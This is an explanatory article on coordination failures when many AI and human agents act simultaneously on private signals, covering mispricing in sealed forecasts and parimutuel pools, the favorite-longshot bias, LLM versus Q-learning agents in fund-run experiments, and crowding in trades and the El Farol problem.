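# Coordination failures when many AI agents act at once on private signals

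## Private signals, simultaneous choices and two kinds of failure

Coordination failures among AI agents are situations in which many agents each choose sensibly given what they know but together produce a bad result, such as a wrong price, an overcrowded trade or a run on a sound fund. They arise when agents act at the same moment on private signals, which are pieces of information about an uncertain outcome that one agent has and the others do not see. No agent can see what the rest are doing in time to adjust. Economists developed the theory for human bettors, drivers and depositors, but most of it also applies to software because it depends on what each agent knows and when they know it.

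### One hundred agents and a sealed forecast

Suppose a regulator will rule tomorrow on a new drug. Based on past rulings, everyone puts the chance of approval at 30%. One hundred agents each study a different piece of the evidence and get a positive or negative signal. Each agent's chance of a positive signal is 60% if the regulator will approve the drug and 40% if it will reject it. An exchange asks every agent to submit its probability of approval by midnight. It pays each agent for the accuracy of its own figure, under a rule that makes reporting its true estimate the best strategy. The exchange publishes the average as the price, which no agent sees until all the figures are in.

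Bayes' rule tells an agent how far to move from the 30% it started with. Take the chance that approval is coming and the signal is positive, and divide it by the total chance of a positive signal:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%

This is the agent's posterior probability, the probability of an outcome after updating on evidence. The same calculation after a negative signal gives 0.12 / 0.54, or about 22%. So even an agent with a positive signal assigns a higher probability to rejection than to approval, which is correct given its own evidence.

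Suppose sixty of the hundred signals are positive. Sixty agents submit 39%, forty submit 22%, and the exchange publishes a price of 32%. Someone who could see all hundred signals would put the probability of approval above 99.9%. The starting odds of approval are 3 to 7. Each positive signal multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each negative signal divides them by 1.5. The forty negatives cancel forty of the positives, which leaves twenty multiplications by 1.5, a factor of about 3,325. The final odds are roughly 1,425 to 1.

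The agents jointly know that approval is all but certain, the price stands at 32%, and no agent has made a mistake. (The calculation does assume that the agents' errors are independent. A hundred copies of one model reading the same documents might know little more than a single copy.)

### What agents can learn from the final price

If the regulator had been about to reject, the typical count would have been forty positive signals, and the price would have been 29%. That is close to 32%, but the signals behind the two prices support opposite conclusions. An agent that saw the 32% price and knew how the others turn signals into figures could infer the sixty positive signals and raise its own figure to 99.9%. Two standard notions of equilibrium differ in whether agents can use the price this way.

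In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each agent acts without seeing the others' moves, and its rule for acting on its signal is a best response to their rules. The sealed forecast has an equilibrium in which each agent submits 39% after a positive signal and 22% after a negative one. Even if an agent knows that everyone else follows this rule, it does not know how many of them drew a positive signal.

In a rational expectations equilibrium, agents also take account of what the final price reveals, as if they could change their choices after seeing it. A price of 32% does not meet this condition because every agent that saw it would want to change its choice. The only price that does is above 99.9%.

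This second notion is odd because the agents respond to a price that their own responses create. Real markets approximate it by letting trade continue after the first price appears, or by accepting conditional orders such as "buy, but only below this price". A single sealed round of fixed orders allows neither. So in any market, it matters a good deal whether an order can still change once the total is visible.

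Even an agent that sees the price has to work out what it implies about other agents' signals. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether LLM agents, which decide by running a large language model on a description of their situation, can do this. Three agents at a time traded a security that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each held private signals, and all three agents' signals together determined the answer. The agents traded in turn and watched the price move, so their task was easier than that of the agents in the sealed forecast. Galanis also chose securities for which rational, sophisticated traders are guaranteed in theory to bring the price to the right value.

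The first 1,772 markets used eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and the small open models gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. Galanis ran the baseline in January 2026 and varied how hard it was to infer one agent's signals from another's trades. In the two easiest settings, the median market's probability for the correct answer was almost 1. It fell to 0.73 in the third setting and to 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. The hardest setting is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which each player sees the others' faces but not its own, and has to infer its own state from what the others do.

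In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets reached the right price more often in the three easier settings and about as often as before in the hardest. In the hardest setting, failed markets shifted from confidently wrong prices to prices near 0.5. That is better for anyone who relies on the price, but the price still did not reflect the answer, even though the agents had enough information between them to work it out.

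### Mispricing and crowding

Mispricing is a gap between the probability or value that a price implies and the one that all the agents' information combined would support. The drug forecast is an extreme case. A more familiar setting is the parimutuel pool, where all bets go into one pot and those who backed the winning outcome share it. An outcome's market probability is the fraction of the money bet on it. In many pools, these probabilities show a favorite-longshot bias, meaning that likely outcomes win more often than the odds imply and unlikely ones win less often.

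Crowding is a different failure, in which more agents take the same position or resource than it can reward, because none knows how many others will do the same. Suppose a hundred delivery vans each have their own routing agent, and a side road is faster than the highway as long as no more than thirty vans use it. If every agent receives an accurate report that the side road is clear and acts on it, all hundred vans get stuck in traffic. Pooling their information about the road would change nothing, because each agent already knows the road is clear but not how many other vans will take it. Randomizing helps only partly. If each agent independently takes the side road with a probability of 30%, thirty vans will use it on average, but more than thirty will still turn up on about 45% of mornings.

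In finance, a profitable trade plays the role of the side road. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds in many government bond markets that borrow relatively heavily to pursue similar strategies. Market intelligence suggested that funds cutting back those positions had contributed to a rise in French bond yields, though the spillover to other markets was limited. The Bank does not attribute these trades to AI agents, but its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* described how more advanced AI-based strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, without anyone intending it.

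The vans' choice is an example of strategic substitutes, where an action becomes less attractive as more others take it. With strategic complements, it becomes more attractive. For example, a messaging app is worth installing once your friends have it, and a bank depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw before them. Economists often analyze bank runs as global games, which are coordination games where each player sees the underlying state, such as the health of the bank, with a small private error.

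Actions in the same trade can be substitutes at one time and complements at another. While funds are buying in, each new buyer reduces the profit for the rest, so buying is a substitute. Once some funds have to sell, their sales lower the price and put pressure on the others to sell too, so selling is a complement.

The two cases need different remedies. With substitutes, the aim is to spread the agents out, and a live count of vans on the side road will generally help, provided that they do not all react to it at once. With complements, the agents will tend to move together whatever anyone does, so the aim is to have them settle on the better outcome. A live count of withdrawals could do harm here, because seeing others leave gives depositors a reason to leave too. They instead need good reason to believe that the others will stay.

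Mispricing needs a different remedy, one that gets private signals into the price. Letting agents act in turn can do this, because later agents learn from earlier moves. But it can also cause an information cascade, in which agents ignore their own signals because earlier moves outweigh them.

### LLM agents and Q-learning agents

Most experiments on these failures use one of two types of software, and they reach decisions in very different ways.

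A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error which action has paid best in each situation. It keeps a table with one number for every pair of situation and action, its running estimate of what that action pays there. Usually it takes the action with the highest number, and now and then it tries another at random. After each payoff it updates the entry for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

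Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. (In problems with many steps, the payoff also includes a discounted estimate of the value of the best next action.) The agent needs no description of the market and has no model of the other agents, whose behavior affects what it learns only through the payoffs.

An LLM agent reads a description of its situation, options and aim, then reasons to a choice using patterns from its training. It can consider what other agents are likely to do before it has any experience of them, and it can treat a private signal as evidence. In the usual experimental set-up, it does not adjust itself in response to repeated payoffs.

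Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, put both types into the same game, in which investors decide whether to redeem their mutual fund shares. The Q-learning agents all redeemed, even when the fund's economic fundamentals were strong. The cause is a learning pattern called the hot stove effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that redeeming always pays 0.95, the agent's estimate for staying invested is 1.00, and α is 0.1. If the fund defaults once and staying pays nothing, the estimate for staying drops to 0.90, below the 0.95 from redeeming, and the agent starts to redeem. Since it updates only its estimate for the action it takes, it rarely finds out that the default was a fluke.

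The LLM agents never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. They failed to coordinate in the middle range, where theory allows two outcomes, everyone staying or everyone redeeming. Identical copies of a model with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some stayed and others redeemed. When Anand and colleagues gave each agent its own noisy signal about the fundamentals, the LLM agents' beliefs moved closer together and they took the same action, while the Q-learning agents did not respond to the signals. Private signals therefore do not always cause coordination failures; in this game they gave the LLM agents information to reason from. The May 2026 bulletin does not name the language model, so it is hard to say how far the result extends to other models.

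Mispricing and crowding require no agreement among the agents and often leave them worse off. This distinguishes both failures from deliberate collusion, in which agents coordinate on an outcome that profits all of them at someone else's expense.

### How far AI agents trade today

Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share volumes in the United States and other major markets. Agents that choose and place their own trades with little supervision are much rarer, at least inside large firms. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms for now mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, but that this could change quickly.

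It had not changed much by the fall. In October the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, published a survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had systems with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that about a hundred firms completed the full questionnaire, so 2% is perhaps two firms. It also cited the Financial Times as reporting that fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI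 decide trades at all.

Retail investors are moving faster. On May 27, the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. Each agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money in that account. At launch, agents could trade only stocks. Robinhood (2026) later announced that by late September customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Those tools include market data, so the number of trades is presumably far lower. The company also announced agents inside its own app for customers with no technical skill. Customers approve each trade by hand unless they turn that setting off.

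*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer chose among GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, all newer than the models in Galanis's markets. Robinhood has roughly 29 million customers, and eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents. Roberts raises the possibility that such agents might one day move into or out of an asset together. Many of them will probably be running the same model, because there are few to choose from and GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of the year.

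## Parimutuel pools: why informed bets placed at the same moment leave the odds wrong

A parimutuel pool turns the sealed forecast into a contest for money, in which the winning bets split the pool. If the pool holds $100 and $40 of that is on the winning horse, each winning dollar collects $2.50. (Racetracks first deduct a fee, which the examples here leave out.) A board shows provisional odds while betting is open, but every bet pays at the final odds, no matter when the bettor placed it. Bettors cannot make a bet conditional on the final odds.

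Pools are useful for research because the odds can soon be checked against the result of the race. In 1949 Richard Griffith compared American racing odds with results and found the favorite-longshot bias, which many later studies confirmed. Several explanations assume that bettors misjudge small chances or enjoy risk. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, derived the bias without either assumption. Their bettors hold private signals, reason correctly and bet at the same moment.

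### The model

There are two possible outcomes, 1 and 2, and all bettors start with the same probability q that outcome 1 will happen. Each bettor receives a private signal and updates q to a private belief p. The signals are independent given the true outcome. Each bettor then stakes one unit on the outcome with the higher expected payout, without seeing the other bets.

Let G(p|1) be the chance that a bettor's belief in outcome 1 is p or lower when outcome 1 is true, and G(p|2) the same chance when outcome 2 is true. Bettors tend to believe more strongly in outcome 1 when it is true, so low beliefs are rarer then and G(p|1) is smaller than G(p|2).

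Suppose everyone backs outcome 1 if their belief is above some threshold t, and outcome 2 otherwise. In a very large pool, the split of the money is then predictable for each true outcome. If outcome 1 is true, a fraction 1 − G(t|1) of bettors back it, so each winning unit collects 1 / [1 − G(t|1)]. If outcome 2 is true, a fraction G(t|2) back it and each winning unit collects 1 / G(t|2). A bettor with belief p therefore expects:

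- p / [1 − G(t|1)] from a bet on outcome 1
- (1 − p) / G(t|2) from a bet on outcome 2

Someone whose belief is exactly at the threshold must expect the same from either bet. Setting the two expressions equal, with p = t, gives the condition for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium:

p / (1 − p) = [1 − G(p|1)] / G(p|2)

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so only one threshold satisfies it.

Now suppose an observer sees all the bets after the pool closes. Call c the chance that a bettor backs outcome 1 when it is true, and d the chance that a bettor backs it when it is false. Since c is larger than d, every bet on outcome 1 is evidence for it. After m bets on outcome 1 and n bets on outcome 2, Bayes' rule gives these odds in favor of outcome 1:

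[q / (1 − q)] × (c / d)^m × [(1 − c) / (1 − d)]^n

The market probability is m / (m + n), while the posterior probability also depends on the number of independent bets and how much each one reveals. As the pool grows, the posterior approaches 0 or 1, but the market probability approaches c or d.

### Six bets in ten

One example uses the distributions G(p|1) = p² and G(p|2) = 1 − (1 − p)², with a starting probability of 1/2. At p = 1/2, both sides of the equilibrium condition equal 1 (the right side is 0.75 / 0.75). The threshold is therefore 1/2, and bettors back whichever outcome they think more likely. When outcome 1 is true, one bettor in four has a belief below 1/2, so three in four back the true outcome. Three in four also back outcome 2 when it is true.

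A bet on outcome 1 is then three times as likely if outcome 1 is true as if outcome 2 is true (0.75 / 0.25). Each bet on outcome 1 therefore multiplies the posterior odds of outcome 1 by three, and each bet on outcome 2 divides them by three. If six of ten bettors choose outcome 1, the four opposing bets cancel four of the six, and the remaining two give odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. The posterior probability of outcome 1 is then 0.9, while the market probability is 0.6.

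Only the margin between the two sides affects the posterior here. The pools below all have a margin of two bets.

| Bets on outcome 1 | Bets on outcome 2 | Market probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 51 | 49 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The bias is reversed in the smallest pool. When both bettors agree, the market probability is 1.0, even though two bettors who are each right three times in four can both be wrong. In *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) explain the reversal by the balance of information and noise. When there are few bettors or their signals are weak, a lopsided pool is mostly due to luck, and the market probability is too extreme. Lotto is the limiting case because nobody knows anything about the draw. A popular combination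 is no more likely to win than any other, and if it does win, more people share the prize.

The reversal in the two-person pool also depends on each bettor putting the whole stake on one outcome. Suppose instead that the two bettors can divide their stakes, and that each has a signal that is right 75% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that each would put between 75% and 90% of their stake on the outcome their signal favors. When the signals agree, the market probability falls in that same range, below the posterior of 90%, so the ordinary bias returns.

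Large pools produce a bias far bigger than anything at a racetrack. If 60 of 100 bets are on outcome 1, the odds that it occurs are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. In a pool of unlimited size, one horse gets 75% of the money and always wins, while the other gets 25% and never does. But real races are partly unpredictable, even to someone with everyone's information. If all the signals together identified the winner only 80% of the time, horses with 75% of the money would win 80% of their races and horses with 25% would win 20%, so the bias would be mild. Errors shared by many bettors would weaken the bias in the same way. If the signals together identified the winner only 70% of the time, the bias would reverse even in a very large pool.

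### Why foresight does not fix the odds

Every bettor in the large pool can work out beforehand that the winning outcome will attract 75% of the money, that it should attract more, and that a winning unit will pay 1.33, but not which outcome will win. A bettor who gives outcome 1 a 40% chance expects 0.4 × 1.33 = 0.53 from backing it and 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.80 from backing outcome 2, and so backs outcome 2. If outcome 1 is true, that bet makes the odds less accurate.

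Bettors do adjust for what they can predict. If the signals stay the same but outcome 1 starts at a probability of 30%, as in the drug forecast, the equilibrium threshold is about 42%. Bettors who give outcome 1 a probability between 42% and 50% now back it even though they expect it to lose, because a win would pay about 1.64 per unit bet, compared with 1.16 for outcome 2. Outcome 1 gets 61% of the money if it is true and 14% if it is false. Both figures are still wrong as probabilities, since the full set of bets reveals the answer with near certainty.

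The favorite at the close always wins in this pool, but the rules do not allow a bet on whichever outcome that turns out to be. If bettors could revise their bets after seeing the final odds, they would all move to the favorite, its market probability would reach 1, and each unit bet on it would pay back exactly 1. This is the rational expectations equilibrium, in which no bias remains.

Adding bettors does not bring the pool closer to this result. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast the pool with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers each name the price at which they will trade. Philip Reny and Motty Perry showed in 2006 that the auction's equilibrium approaches rational expectations as the number of traders grows. By naming a price, traders make their orders conditional, which a pool does not allow.

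### Why informed bettors wait

If people with good information bet early, others could learn from their bets, and the final odds would be closer to the truth. But betting first rarely pays. *The Timing of Bets and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) models a market where betting stays open for several periods and a public board shows the running totals. Some money comes from people betting for fun, which gives informed bettors something to win. Each informed bettor chooses when to bet and is too small to move the odds alone.

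Suppose an informed bettor has good news about horse A and bets on it early, where others can see. The others now think better of A and bet on it too. Because every bet pays at the final odds, their money reduces the first bettor's payout. In an ordinary stock market, by contrast, an early buyer keeps the low price they paid. Waiting also lets a bettor learn from anyone who bets early. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that an equilibrium exists in which all the informed bettors wait for the last period, and that it is the only one in symmetric cases. Since they all wait, none of them learns anything from the board.

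Large bettors also have an incentive to bet early when they share the same information. If several of them know that a horse is underpriced, they have nothing to hide from each other, and each wants to bet before the others' money shortens the odds. In the model, all of them, or all but one, bet in the first period. This could explain why a good deal of money arrives well before the race. It also implies that early odds mostly reflect information that informed bettors share, while bets based on private information arrive at the end.

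### Twenty years of Japanese odds

Final odds alone cannot show whether late private bets cause the bias. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) uses the interim odds that the Japan Racing Association publishes about every five minutes. The data run from 2004 to 2023, with 894,127 horse entries in the main analysis. Only about a quarter of the money was in the pool 20 minutes before a race, and nearly half arrived in the last five minutes.

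If the final odds reflected everything bettors knew, two horses with the same final odds would return the same on average, regardless of how their odds got there. Hanyu and colleagues tested this by relating the return on a one-yen bet to the final odds and to the percentage change in the odds over the last five minutes. The coefficient on the late change was −0.3559, so a horse whose odds had shortened by 10% returned on average about 3.6 yen more per 100 yen bet than a horse with the same final odds whose odds had not changed. The coefficient shrank to −0.1674 for changes over the last ten minutes and −0.0702 for changes over the last twenty.

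One would expect this if late bets are based on private information that the final odds only partly reflect. Late public news would also move the odds, but it should not leave a gap in returns, because bettors who all knew the news could account for it in their bets.

Late betting seems to account for only part of the bias. With final odds as the only explanatory variable, each extra point of odds lowered the return by 0.0016 yen per yen bet, so a horse at odds of 60 returned about 8 yen less per 100 yen than a horse at odds of 10. After adjustment for late changes, the drop per point was 0.0012 yen, about a quarter smaller. The rest of the bias may come from other causes, or from private bets that five-minute snapshots do not isolate.

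Bettors can't easily profit from this. The informative change is complete only once betting has closed, and changes in earlier periods mostly did not predict returns, with the one clear exception of the period from ten to five minutes before the race. Bettors who back horses with late support also have to make up for the 20% that the association deducts from the pool.

Hanyu and colleagues also tested other predictions of the theory, with mixed results. The bias was weaker on very wet tracks, where private information about a horse should be worth less. It was also weaker in quinella bets, which require the bettor to pick the first two horses in either order. That pool has far more possible outcomes, so each one has less money bet on it and more noise. The quinella slope was only −0.00011, partly because quinella odds average over 500, compared with about 67 for win odds. After a rough adjustment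 for this difference in scale, the bias was about half as large as in the win pool.

The theory also predicts a stronger bias in pools with more informed bettors, but in the Japanese data, the total amount bet on a race had no detectable effect on the bias. Hanyu and colleagues suggest this is because Japanese pools are already large, and because famous races draw casual bettors who add money but little information. Both explanations are plausible, but the Japanese data still don't support the prediction. Ottaviani and Sørensen do cite two earlier studies that found a smaller or reversed bias when there were few bettors per outcome.

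### Rival explanations

Griffith thought that people overestimate small chances. In 1965 Martin Weitzman proposed that bettors enjoy risk and accept a lower average return for a chance at a large prize. Either tendency would draw too much money to longshots, even in a pool where everybody could see the final odds. These explanations concern human tastes and errors, so they might not apply to software that correctly maximizes its expected winnings. The timing problem would still affect such software because it comes from the rules of the pool.

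Differences of opinion can also produce the bias, as Mukhtar Ali showed in 1977. Suppose a favorite has an 80% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Each bettor sees the odds and backs the favorite if their own estimate is higher than its market probability. The pool balances at about 71%, because 71% of the bettors have estimates above that figure. The typical bettor's estimate is right, but the market probability is 9 points too low. Unlike the bettors in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, these bettors treat their disagreement as a matter of opinion, so they learn nothing from the odds and letting them revise their bets would change nothing.

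The favourite-longshot bias also appears in bookmakers' odds, and this is the hardest evidence for the timing explanation to account for. A bookmaker fixes the payout when the customer places the bet, so later bets cannot change it. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, documents the bias in 56,004 professional tennis matches between 2011 and June 2022. In his model, gamblers disagree and bookmakers dislike risk. Bets on longshots make a bookmaker's profits more variable, so bookmakers offer worse odds on them. In an older explanation by Hyun Song Shin, bookmakers set biased odds to protect themselves against insiders who know the result.

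Whelan also doubts that many people have private information about major sports, where the media cover every team closely. The objection is weaker for horse racing, where trainers and stable staff may know things the public does not. It would apply to AI agents that all work from the same public data, since the model assumes each bettor knows something the others do not.

These explanations are compatible, and the bias probably has several causes. The reversal in Lotto does little to distinguish between them, since it follows from the payout rule whatever the players' tastes. The Japanese data are more useful because they show that horses with the same final odds returned different amounts depending on what happened in the last five minutes. Private information that arrives late would explain this difference, which love of risk alone does not.

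### Laboratory tests with people

In a laboratory, the researcher knows what every bettor knows and can calculate the correct odds. Plott, Wit and Yang (2003), in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, ran betting pools in a simpler and a more complex setting. Rational expectations described the odds best in the simpler setting, but models in which traders used only their private information were more accurate in the complex one. A small favorite-longshot bias also appeared.

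The original data are lost, so Kálovcová and Ortmann repeated the experiment, with a few changes, on 109 students (*Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, 2009). One of six letters was the winner. Each student saw three random draws from an urn that held five copies of the winning letter and two of each other letter. The students then bought tickets on the letters while watching the odds, and the pool closed at a random moment between two and five minutes after it opened.

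Kálovcová and Ortmann compared the final market probabilities with those that all the draws together would support. Their distance measure is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The students could see the odds throughout, and the average distance was 0.495. It would have been only slightly larger, 0.515, if every student had ignored the odds and bet everything on the letter that their own draws favored. The most accurate individual belief in the group was closer than the market, at 0.380.

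Individual bets followed the odds more closely than they followed the students' own draws, and about a third of the money went on letters that their draws gave them no reason to choose. In pilot sessions, some participants waited until just before the close and put everything on the favorite. This usually paid, but it kept their own information out of the odds. To discourage it, Kálovcová and Ortmann paid for only four randomly chosen rounds, which made the strategy riskier.

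*Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) reports an experiment in which people in groups of eight bet one at a time. Each person received a signal that was right three times in four, as in the worked example, and saw the earlier bets before choosing between two outcomes. The favorite-longshot bias appeared when people only placed bets. When the same people also had to state how likely each outcome was, the bias disappeared, along with nearly all bets on a longshot against the bettor's own signal. The journal version (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2012) describes the bias as reduced. The rules of the pool were the same in both cases, so some of the bias in this experiment must have come from how people reasoned about their bets.

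Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues, however, in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, attributed the bias in their own laboratory pools to betting before the market had settled into equilibrium, not to individual psychology. They made the odds more accurate with two changes to the rules. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that both the rules and the bettors' reasoning can produce the bias. A designer of AI agents could change either, for example by having each agent write down its probabilities before it bets, though the evidence that this helps comes from studies of people.

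### A pool of Claude agents

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, published in July 2026, Qian ran parimutuel pools with copies of Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment measures agents' gains relative to each other and does not test for the favorite-longshot bias. Qian publicly committed to the predictions and pass marks before the runs they applied to.

The unknown state consisted of three random bits, giving eight equally likely possibilities. Each agent received a private signal, such as the value of one bit, and gave a probability for each state. Qian calculated how the agents' wealth would grow if each spread its money across the states in proportion to those probabilities. For example, an agent that knows one bit rules out four states and puts 25% of its money on each of the other four. When the agents have equal wealth, the market probability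 of a state is the average of their probabilities for it, as in the sealed forecast.

When the true state is revealed, an agent's wealth is multiplied by its own probability for that state divided by the market probability. The market probability is the same for every agent, so it cancels in a comparison of two agents. This leads to the gap law, under which the difference between two agents' average growth rates equals the difference in how much information they have. Qian measures both in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. Learning one bit doubles the probability an agent can give the true state, for example from 1/8 to 1/4, so one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

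Qian tested the law with four arrangements of signals. In some, each agent saw a different bit, and in others the signals overlapped, were identical or contained errors. The largest deviation was 0.0457 nats, just under the pass mark of 0.05. The law is an identity for an agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so the test mainly checked whether the agents' stated probabilities were accurate, and mostly they were. The largest deviation came from an agent that was slightly too cautious about one signal and stated probabilities worth 1.301 nats when its evidence supported 1.386.

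Agents handled combined evidence less well. In the noisy arrangement, each agent saw a different bit through a sensor that was wrong 10% of the time. An agent that saw all three readings should have gained 1.104 nats, but its probabilities were worth only 0.638, so it lost more than 40% of the information.

Qian also ran a live market in which agents chose their own bets for 40 rounds and carried their wealth forward. Three agents observed the same bit, one perfectly, one through a sensor that was wrong 10% of the time, and one through a sensor that was wrong 25% of the time. In all five runs, the agent that saw the bit perfectly finished with at least 99.9% of the money. In four runs, the agents' final wealth ranked in the same order as the accuracy of their information, and in the fifth the two weaker agents tied at zero.

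Two agents that see the same bit should stay equally rich, but a separate check on these clones failed. Qian required their final wealth to differ by no more than 10% of their average in at least four of five runs. They finished equal in two. In two others, their combined money was split 75% to 25% and 37.5% to 62.5%. The fifth run had no score because nobody bet on the winning state in one round. Qian attributes the gaps to agents betting all their money each round. The model's answers vary slightly between calls, and one unlucky bet could lose a clone money it could not win back. Differences in wealth among AI agents may therefore reflect luck as well as knowledge, at least when they stake everything each round.

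An agent that wins nearly all the money in the pool also sets its odds. This did no harm in Qian's live market, because the losing agents had only noisier readings of a bit that the winner saw perfectly. It would do harm if the losers knew something the winner didn't. Suppose one agent knows two of the three bits, another knows only the third, and both start with equal wealth. The first bets half its wealth on the true state and the second bets a quarter, so the market probability is 0.375. The first agent's wealth doubles relative to the second's every round, reaching 1,024 times as much after ten rounds. The market probability rises toward 0.5 and stays there, even though the two agents' combined information identifies the state with certainty.

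When agents are equally informed, the price does not improve at all. In one of Qian's arrangements, three agents each know a different bit. Each puts 0.25 on the true state, so its market probability is also 0.25, when it should be 1. All three get back what they staked every round. The gap law holds perfectly, since the agents have equal information and equal growth, but the payouts do not move the price toward the truth. Anyone who could read the final odds could still identify the true state, because it has 25% of the money and no other state has more than about 17%.

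## Crowding: too many agents in the same trade or queue

The delivery vans on the side road all had the same accurate information, unlike the bettors in a parimutuel pool, and lacked only a count of how many vans were taking that road. Traders in a financial market can also share accurate information without knowing how many others are acting on it.

### Trades with no anchor in value

Economists usually expect professional investors to make prices more accurate. If a stock is too cheap, professionals buy it until the price corrects, and the more money they have, the sooner this happens. Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, argued that this correction can fail when traders use what he called unanchored strategies, in which they do not compare the price with any estimate of what the asset is worth. Kobal (2010), in a digest of the same title, gives two examples: buying small-company stocks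 in December in the hope of a seasonal rally, and buying stocks that are about to join a widely followed index.

A trader with an anchor, meaning an estimate of what the asset is worth, can tell from the price whether a trade is crowded. If you think a share is worth $100 and it costs $90, there is still room to buy, but if it costs $100, enough people have already bought. Without an anchor, a trader can't tell whether the price rose because rivals bought first or because the company had good news.

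In Stein's model, traders always have plenty of money to exploit an opportunity, but none of them knows how much they will collectively invest this time. They are rational, and their expectations are correct on average. As their combined capacity grows, the expected profit from the strategy falls to zero, as in the usual argument. But the price may not settle at the asset's value, and it can end up further from that value than it would without these traders.

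Suppose an asset is worth 100 and trades at 90. Each buyer raises the price by 1 point and expects nine others to buy. All the orders arrive together, and everyone pays the final price.

| Buyers | Final price | Error in the price | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 5 too low | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | none | 0 |
| 20 | 110 | 10 too high | −10 |
| 30 | 120 | 20 too high | −20 |

Five buyers close half the gap between price and value, ten close all of it, and twenty push the price as far above value as it started below. With thirty, the price ends up twice as far from value as it started.

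The buyers' expectations can be reasonable. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a two-thirds chance of five buyers in total and a one-third chance of twenty. The average is ten, and the buyer expects to break even because a two-thirds chance of a 5-point profit offsets a one-third chance of a 10-point loss. So competition can keep the average number of buyers at the right level even though the actual number is always too low or too high. Extra capital makes this worse if it increases how much the number of buyers can vary.

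Buyers with an anchor can avoid the overshoot. If they all know that the asset is worth 100, each can place an order to buy only below that price. When twenty of them arrive, the price rises to 100 and the remaining orders go unfilled. If only five arrive, they can see that the price is still below 100 and buy more. But if twenty well-informed traders all send an unconditional "buy" at the same moment, they will still push the price to 110. They will recognize the mistake afterward and sell, whereas traders without an anchor will see only that the price went up.

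### The MSCI reweighting of 2001

Stein's main example is a change to MSCI's stock indices. MSCI had weighted each company by its total market value, but decided to count only the shares that the public could trade. Funds that track an index have to hold stocks in proportion to their weights, so they would predictably buy the stocks whose weights were going up and sell those whose weights were going down. Arbitrageurs, who trade to profit from price gaps, took the same positions before the first stage of the change on November 30, 2001.

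If the right amount of money had gone into this trade, prices would have adjusted beforehand and little would have happened on the day of the reweighting. According to Kobal, at least one study found instead that an arbitrageur's position would have lost more than 6% in aggregate that day, which is what one would expect if too many traders had made the same trade. An index change also gives a good example of an unanchored trade, because you can know that funds must buy a stock without knowing what the stock is worth.

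Still, this is one event, and nobody counted the traders. Anyone who bought early and sold before November 30 may have made money, so a loss on the final day doesn't show how the trade did overall. The case makes it plausible that crowding can move prices by several percent, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Stein also argued that borrowing makes crowded trades more dangerous, because losses can force everyone to sell at once, as may have happened to quantitative funds in August 2007.

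### El Farol and the minority game

The best-known model of crowding is the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. It is based on a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursdays and was enjoyable unless too many people came. In the model, 100 people each decide whether to go, and the evening is worthwhile only if no more than 60 turn up. They know how many came in past weeks but can't talk to each other beforehand.

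No forecast that everyone shares can be right. If all 100 people expect 40 to attend, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody goes. Better reasoning won't help, because whatever one person concludes from the attendance record, the other 99 can conclude too.

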